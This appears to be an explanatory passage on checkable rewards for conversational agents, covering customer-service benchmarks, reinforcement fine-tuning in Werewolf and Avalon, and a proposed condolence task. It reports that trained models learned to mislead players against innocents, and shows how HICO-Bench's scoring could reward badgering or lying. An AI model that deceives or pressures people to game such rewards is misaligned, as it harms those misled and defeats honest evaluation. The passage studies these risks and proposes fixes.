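A program can check customer-service tasks because the conversation changes a database. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes τ-bench, which has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. An agent succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's replies contain the required text. In a later version, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the simulated customer also has tools, so the agent may have to guide the customer through a step that the agent can't perform.

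Zhou and colleagues compared real and simulated customers using τ-bench and found that passing such a check was largely unrelated to the quality people perceived. Because the check has only one way to record success, it also can't distinguish an agent that completed the task from one that correctly explained why the rules didn't allow it. *CXBench* (2026) divides the checking much as HICO-Bench does. A program checks the final business records, and a combination of rules and an LLM judge checks how the agent got there.

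Games with hidden roles are harder to learn from because so much happens before anyone wins. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them by talking and then vote them out. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first rewarded models only for winning. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 at one point but ended at about 0.38.

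They then rewarded two skills separately. The first was working out other players' roles, which a program can check because the game assigns them. In Avalon, a game of secret teams, a small Qwen model's accuracy at identifying who was on which side rose from about 55% to 78%. The second skill was influence. The other players voted once without seeing the model's message and again after reading it, and the reward depended on how the votes changed. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of a single message, which isn't possible in a real conversation. After training, the group's decision matched the model's goal 11 to 21 percentage points more often, depending on which model was trained.

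Combining the two rewards worked well in complete games. Models that played all the villagers won about 10% of nine-player games at the start of training and at least 95% near the end. They won between 72% and 96% of games depending on which of nine models played the werewolves. Evaluators who didn't know which games came from trained models rated their strategy at 2.38 out of 5, compared with 1.21 before training. Ratings for playing like a human rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, a difference that could be due to chance.

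Trying to influence other players can backfire if a model doesn't also work out their roles. Zhang and colleagues tested this without training, by telling villagers played by Qwen3-4B to plan how to sway others. The villagers' win rate fell from 21% to 12%, but it rose to 34% when the instructions also told them to work out each player's role. A model that persuades well but misjudges roles may lead the group to vote out a villager.

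The influence reward also does not depend on whether the model's statements are true. In one experiment, five models played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives. All five became better at turning votes against an innocent player. Deception is allowed in this game, but the same reward could teach a model to mislead people outside it. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding agreement may teach conformity, and that rewarding task completion may encourage a model to dominate a discussion or hide its uncertainty.

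### Making a condolence checkable

Part of the condolence problem could be redesigned as a task like those in HICO-Bench. Suppose there are two versions, one in which the grieving colleague would welcome company on Thursday and one in which the colleague wants to be alone. The model and the colleague exchange a few messages, and then each records whether anyone is coming to dinner. A program compares the records with the colleague's wish. The two judges' disagreement about offering dinner would no longer matter for this decision, because the right answer depends on what this colleague wants, which the model can learn by asking tactfully or picking up a hint.

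RLVER's characters also have a hidden wish set in advance, but a language model judges how well each reply suits it. In HICO-Bench, a program checks the outcome instead, so someone has to write down the private facts, every acceptable outcome and a form that can express them. The task must also end when the conversation does, so the program can't check whether the visit actually helped.

The form wouldn't record how the model asked. "Dinner Thursday, yes or no?" and a gentle offer that leaves room to refuse could produce the same two records and get the same 0.8 from the program. HICO-Bench's judge checks for four faults, and coldness isn't one of them, so the blunt message could get the other 0.2 as well.

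Kang and colleagues' figures suggest that a model can plan well without maintaining good relations. The three models that most often passed both checks had relationship ratings between 1.99 and 2.22, lower than every other model except Qwen3-8B. However, the judge was Qwen3.8-Max, which gave itself the highest rating, and the ratings may also partly reward pleasantness that a busy colleague doesn't need. Similarly, across the ten models in *SocialGym*, overall success in the games was only weakly related to scores on two tests of respecting privacy, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.28.

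Pressure isn't among the four faults either. A model could badger the colleague into accepting company, and the plan would pass as long as the colleague's card allowed a visit. Lies count as factual errors if the judge notices them, but a workable plan reached through a lie still earns 0.8, while an honest conversation that ends in the wrong plan earns 0.2. Developers could remove this incentive by giving a reward only when both checks pass, which is how HICO-Bench itself counts success. Qwen3-8B would then have earned a reward in only about a fifth of its conversations at the start, leaving it less to learn from. Programs could also check some statements directly, since a seller's true cost is on record. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a bargaining agent from 2022 that was trained with a penalty for falsehoods.

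Kang and colleagues leave emotional support out of HICO-Bench and caution against forcing such conversations into unsuitable formal goals. For example, a grieving colleague invited to dinner on Thursday may want to be alone but still want a kind message. The correct record of that conversation would show only that nobody is coming to dinner, which is a small part of what matters in a condolence.
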